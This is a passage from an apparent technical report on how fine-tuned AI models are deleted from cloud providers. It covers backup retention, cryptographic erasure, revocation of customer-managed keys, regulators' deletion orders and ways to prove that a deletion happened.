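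Customers can do much of this without help, but the details vary by service.

| Service | What the customer can delete alone | What needs a request, a wait or someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Deployments, fine-tuned models and uploaded training files | Copies in subscriptions the customer doesn't control |
| Fireworks | Uploaded datasets, once the job ends | Early deletion of checkpoints and logs, and deletion of answers generated during reinforcement fine-tuning |
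| Tinker | Checkpoints, by run, type or date | Copies that someone has downloaded or uploaded elsewhere |
| Amazon Bedrock | Deployments and custom models | Distilled models tied to reserved capacity |

Fireworks AI usually deletes checkpoints after 30 days, and customers who want them deleted sooner have to ask their account team. They also have to ask for the deletion of answers a model generates during reinforcement fine-tuning, for which the company gives no automatic expiry. Customers who keep their dataset in their own cloud storage can cut off Fireworks' access to it when the job ends, but this doesn't affect the checkpoints. Exported models have their own rules, and Fireworks tells customers to ask which periods apply.

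Tinker gives customers the most direct control. Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint* describes a command that permanently deletes every checkpoint from a training run, and only the run's owner can use it. A customer could overlook some checkpoints because the listing command shows only 20 by default, and the manual's example shows three with 1,789 hidden. The deletion command can filter by type, but the manual lists only training and sampling checkpoints as options. Deleting the whole run is safer because a customer who deletes only those two types might leave exported weights behind.

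According to AWS, customers can't delete a distilled model (a small model trained to imitate a larger one) on Bedrock until they remove its deployment or reserved capacity. AWS's *Delete a Provisioned Throughput or cancel auto renew* says that customers can't delete committed capacity before its term ends. These rules could delay a model's deletion until the end of the term, unless AWS lets the customer move the capacity to another model.

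### Waiting for backups to expire

Google Cloud publishes one of the clearer timelines for deleting customer data, in a policy from May 2024 that doesn't mention tuned models. Google aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a request, and a recovery period of up to 30 days may follow in case the request was a mistake. Removing the data from active systems generally takes about two months. Backups can take longer because each is a snapshot containing many customers' data, and Google retires whole snapshots on a schedule. It commits to finishing the deletion within 180 days.

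Microsoft also takes up to 180 days to delete a customer's data after the customer ends a subscription. It keeps the data for 90 days so that the customer can retrieve it, then deletes it, including cached and backup copies, within another 90. These periods don't apply when a customer deletes one model but keeps the subscription, so the insurer would have to ask how long its deleted model stays in backups.

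Backups can last several times longer than a short retention period. Fireworks' managed storage runs on Google Cloud Storage. If Google's maximum backup retention applies, a checkpoint that Fireworks deletes after 30 days could remain in a backup until day 210. At the 0.1% yearly chance of a breach assumed earlier, that would raise the file's chance of exposure from about 0.008% to 0.058%, if the backups are as easy to break into as the main store.

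Restoring a backup can also bring back a deleted model. If a disk fails and the provider restores last month's snapshot, any model in it that has since been deleted comes back. The provider needs a list of deletions, stored separately from the backups, so that it can repeat those deletions after each restore.

### Cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure avoids most of this wait. If the provider has encrypted a 141-gigabyte model with a 256-bit key, destroying every copy of the key makes the model unreadable, including any encrypted copies in backups. Google Cloud uses this method in Cloud Storage and says it can make data unrecoverable before the backups holding it expire.

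Two-level encryption makes it harder to erase one file this way. Because the encrypted data key is stored beside the file, a backup of the folder contains both. If the provider deletes the data key from the main store but keeps the master key, anyone who can use the master key can still open the backup. To erase one model, the provider has to destroy a master key that protects only that model, or keep the encrypted data keys out of long-lived backups.

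The current US guidance is the second revision of NIST SP 800-88, which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published in September 2025 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It replaced a version from 2014. Private companies can follow it voluntarily. Chandramouli and Hibbard's July 2025 draft, whose wording may differ from the final text, notes that cryptographic erasure may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage, because customers can't reach the physical disks. It recommends considering the method under conditions that include these:

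- **Encryption came first.** All the data was encrypted before anyone stored it. A checkpoint that the training software first writes to a local disk in readable form would fail this test.
- **The keys are findable.** The organisation knows where the keys are stored and can erase those locations.
- **No key survives.** The organisation destroys every copy of the keys, including any in backups or held by a third party for emergencies.

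NIST says the final version expands the types of keys that organisations may use for erasure and clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device are "potentially acceptable". This matters for customer-managed keys, which are usually kept in a separate key service. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says the final version requires at least 128 bits of security strength and detailed records of how the organisation handled the keys.

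That strength requirement could be a problem for some Microsoft customers. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest*, a guide from around 2024, says the service accepts only 2,048-bit RSA keys as customer-managed keys. NIST rates these keys at about 112 bits of strength, because factoring a long number is much easier than trying every possible key. If BitRaser's summary is right, destroying such a key wouldn't fully meet the guideline, though this would matter less if the file were deleted too.

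### What revoking a customer-managed key does

Revoking a customer-managed key stops the provider's software from using the key, but it often leaves a usable copy of the model somewhere. Customers may assume that revoking the key deletes their model.

| Copy of the model | Effect of revoking the key |
|---|---|
| File stored only under that key | Unreadable until someone restores access |
| Model already deployed at Microsoft | Keeps running until someone deletes the deployment |
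| Fireworks training job in progress | Fails after about five minutes |
| Final weights at Fireworks | None, because customer keys don't cover them yet |
| Exported copy | None |
| Copy stored under a different key | None |

Microsoft says that revoking the key stops customers from deploying fine-tuned models or training new ones, but that existing deployments continue to answer requests. It describes the same behaviour for hubs, a type of shared workspace. The serving machine already has the decrypted weights in memory, so it doesn't need the key again. If the insurer revoked its key without deleting the deployment, the model trained on medical details would stay in use.

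Fireworks AI's *Customer-Managed Encryption Keys (CMEK)* describes a faster way to cut off access during training. The software keeps a decrypted data key for about five minutes, then has to call the customer's key service again. But the customer's key covers only the datasets and intermediate checkpoints of LoRA jobs. Fireworks lists encryption of the final weights as coming soon, so for now revoking the key does not make the finished model unreadable.

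Regional copies create another gap. Microsoft requires the key and the service that uses it to be in the same region, so a copy in another region needs a different key, and revoking head office's key would not affect it. Changing keys can also defeat a later erasure. If a customer switches from its own key to a Microsoft-managed one, Microsoft encrypts the resource with the new key, so destroying the old key after that probably erases nothing in the main store.

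Replacing a key with a newer version doesn't re-encrypt existing files at either company. The old version still protects them, so customers who want to erase everything have to destroy both versions.

Revocation is also reversible. Fireworks AI says that access resumes when a customer re-enables a key, but elsewhere in the same guide it warns that disabling a key makes the data "permanently unrecoverable". Only the first statement can be right for a key that still exists. Permanent erasure requires destroying the key. Microsoft requires customers to turn on Soft Delete and Do Not Purge, which keep a deleted key recoverable for a set period and stop anyone from destroying it sooner. These settings protect against deletion by accident or by an angry employee, but they prevent a Microsoft customer from erasing a model immediately by deleting its key.

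Destroying a key may also erase too much. Fireworks AI considers one key per account sufficient, but a customer with only one key can't destroy it to delete one model without losing everything else encrypted under it. An account can hold several keys, so a customer could ask for a new one before starting a sensitive project.

### When one customer's file depends on another's

Shared storage can prevent a provider from deleting a file at all. The following is an inference from how deltas work, since whether sharing blocks deletion depends on how a provider sets up its store.

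Suppose customer A's fine-tuned weights in the toy model are [[2.1, 0.9], [0.2, 3.1]] and customer B's are [[2.1, 1.0], [0.2, 3.0]]. To save space, the provider stores B's model as a delta from A's, which is [[0, 0.1], [0, −0.1]]. If A now asks for deletion, the provider has to rebuild B's model first:

1. Add the delta to A's weights, which gives B's complete weights.
2. Subtract the base weights, [[2, 1], [0, 3]], and store the result, [[0.1, 0], [0.2, 0]], as B's new delta.
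3. Check that the base and the new delta reproduce B's model exactly.
4. Delete A's file and B's old delta.

The provider has to delete the old delta because subtracting it from B's weights would give A's model. Any backup containing the old delta therefore counts as a partial copy of A's model until the backup expires.

Deleting one model could affect many customers. Lan and colleagues compressed each tensor separately, and the best references for four randomly chosen tensors in one Qwen model came from four different models. At the speeds they measured, decompressing a 141-gigabyte model takes about five seconds and recompressing it takes about six, so processing 40 dependent models would take under eight minutes, plus the time to download and upload them. Getting permission to decrypt 40 customers' files is harder, and if one of those customers has revoked its key, A's deletion has to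 wait.

Separate customer keys largely prevent this kind of sharing, because B's model would need A's key to load. Storing the models without sharing uses some extra space, but it lets each customer delete a model without involving anyone else.

Customers may still share physical disks. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing a whole device, because it is hard to be sure data from one part didn't spill into another. But they accept that a data centre may need to erase one customer's data while keeping the rest, and they suggest separate encryption keys for this. SNIA (2024), a storage industry association, describes a newer standard that lets a drive use a different key for each read or write, which makes this kind of erasure more precise.

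### When the law requires deleting the model

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company, over its use of customers' photos to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms as well as the photos, and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Under a 2023 FTC settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its facial recognition system and anything developed from them and, unlike Everalbum, had to direct third parties to do the same.

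These settlements bind only the companies they name, but a similar order against the insurer could lead it to instruct its provider to delete the model. An order covering everything derived from the letters would probably include the checkpoints and later models from step 4.

The main European guidance is Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, by the European Data Protection Board, a body of national privacy regulators. The board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, is insignificant, given the means people are reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide this case by case. If a company developed a model unlawfully, they can fine the company or order it to delete part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself,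 depending on what is proportionate.

The board lists resistance to membership inference among the factors regulators can consider. Ran and colleagues' attacks on LoRA fine-tunes are therefore relevant evidence, though they don't settle whether an adapter contains personal data. The legal position could also change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the EU's data-protection law, including its definition of personal data.

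Storing customers' models as adapters makes these orders easier to comply with. If the unlawful data was only in the insurer's letters, deleting the adapter and its copies leaves the base model untouched. If an order required deleting the base model, every customer's adapter would stop working.

### Evidence of deletion

The simplest evidence that a model has been deleted is that the customer's attempts to list, deploy and download it all fail. This shows that the customer can no longer access the model in the usual ways, but its files may still exist in a recovery area or a backup.

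Provider logs can show which program deleted each file and when, but the provider writes them, so the customer has to trust that they are complete. Customer-managed keys give the customer a separate record, because every request from Fireworks to use the key appears in the customer's own cloud logs, including requests that fail after the customer revokes access. A customer who sees no successful requests for six months has good evidence that nobody used that key, but learns nothing about copies encrypted with other keys. With Amazon's default encryption, customers can't inspect how AWS uses the keys.

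Reading the disk afterwards may not confirm that the model is gone. SNIA says that cryptographic erasure can leave a drive unable to read its own scrambled contents, because the error-correction codes no longer match, so the check fails even if the erasure worked. The industry has been developing a way for drives to allow such checks. SNIA also asks how anyone could prove that all copies of a key are gone. This is the same problem as proving that all copies of a model are gone, although a key is a much smaller file.

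A certificate of deletion records what someone did. The form in Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft asks for the device's serial number, the method, the tool, the verification method and a signature. A customer's model has no serial number, so a provider could record these details instead:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| File and hash | Claims letters, job 3, epoch 5, with its hash |
| Related files | Five checkpoints, one Swedish copy, no later models |
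| Deployments | Both serving machines wiped on March 2, 2027 |
| Keys | Customer-managed key 17, destroyed on June 1, 2027 |
| Last backup expires | August 29, 2027 |
| Exceptions | None |
| Confirmed by | The provider's storage manager and the insurer |

The hash will identify the file if it turns up later, unless someone has converted it to another format or rounded its weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that if an organisation loses track of storage devices at earlier stages of their use, its records show only that "specific media was sanitized", not whether it is erasing everything it should. Similarly, a certificate for six deleted files does not show whether a seventh, missing from the inventory, was also deleted.

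An independent auditor can check whether deletion usually works. Suppose the auditor picks 300 files at random that should have been deleted and searches the main store and the backups for each one. If 1% of deletions fail, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 10,000 fails, the chance is 3%. The auditor can also restore an old backup to test whether the provider repeats its deletions. But an auditor can search only the places the provider discloses or the auditor discovers.

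*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a test that gives stronger proof of deletion on small devices. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's entire memory, and the device has to prove that it stored all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so no room is left for anything else. The test works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and the device can't send its old contents elsewhere. A cloud server meets neither condition, because it has network connections and access to almost unlimited storage.

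Broadbent and Islam's *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020) shows that a recipient of data encrypted in quantum states can prove it has given up the ability to read that data, even if the key leaks later. The proof works because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so it does not extend to model weights. Weights are ordinary files, and anyone who can read them can copy them without leaving a mark on the original.
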